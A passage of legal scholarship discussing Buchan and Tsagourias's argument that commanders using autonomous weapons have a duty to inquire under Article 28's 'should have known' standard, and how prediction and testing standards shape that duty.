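Buchan and Tsagourias reply to this kind of objection by arguing that commanders have a duty to inquire. The ICTY held superiors liable only if they already had information that should have alerted them to crimes. The "should have known" test in Article 28 goes further, because it requires superiors to look for information. Commanders who use autonomous weapons therefore cannot excuse themselves by saying that they do not understand technology. They have to learn what the weapon can and cannot do, question the information it gives them, and install updates that would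 make it more accurate. They also have to respond to reports of defects, including press reports.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders need a "sufficiently sound understanding" of a weapon to be confident that it will comply with IHL, and the ability to intervene if necessary. They do not think commanders must predict every aspect of its behaviour. But in the same article they say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon whose behaviour cannot be reliably predicted in the environment where it will be used, so the commander's duty to inquire includes a good deal of prediction.

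Their reply relies on Article 28 for the criminal penalty for failing to inquire, and that article does not fit a machine. Without it, a commander who never asks questions may face only disciplinary action. States could close this gap by making it an offence under national law to launch an autonomous weapon without reading its stated limits. Written limits would also help prosecutors. Bo and colleagues note that using a weapon outside the conditions approved in its legal review can serve as evidence of intent or knowledge.

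A duty on commanders does not help much if the army avoids looking for faults. If testers never try the munition near weather radars, every commander can truthfully say they know of no problem. The prediction standard addresses this because a commander who does not know what might trigger the weapon may not launch it. The understanding standard has the same effect only if a lack of testing counts as a reason not to be confident. The army then has a strong reason to test the munition near weather radars, because it cannot use the munition there until it does.
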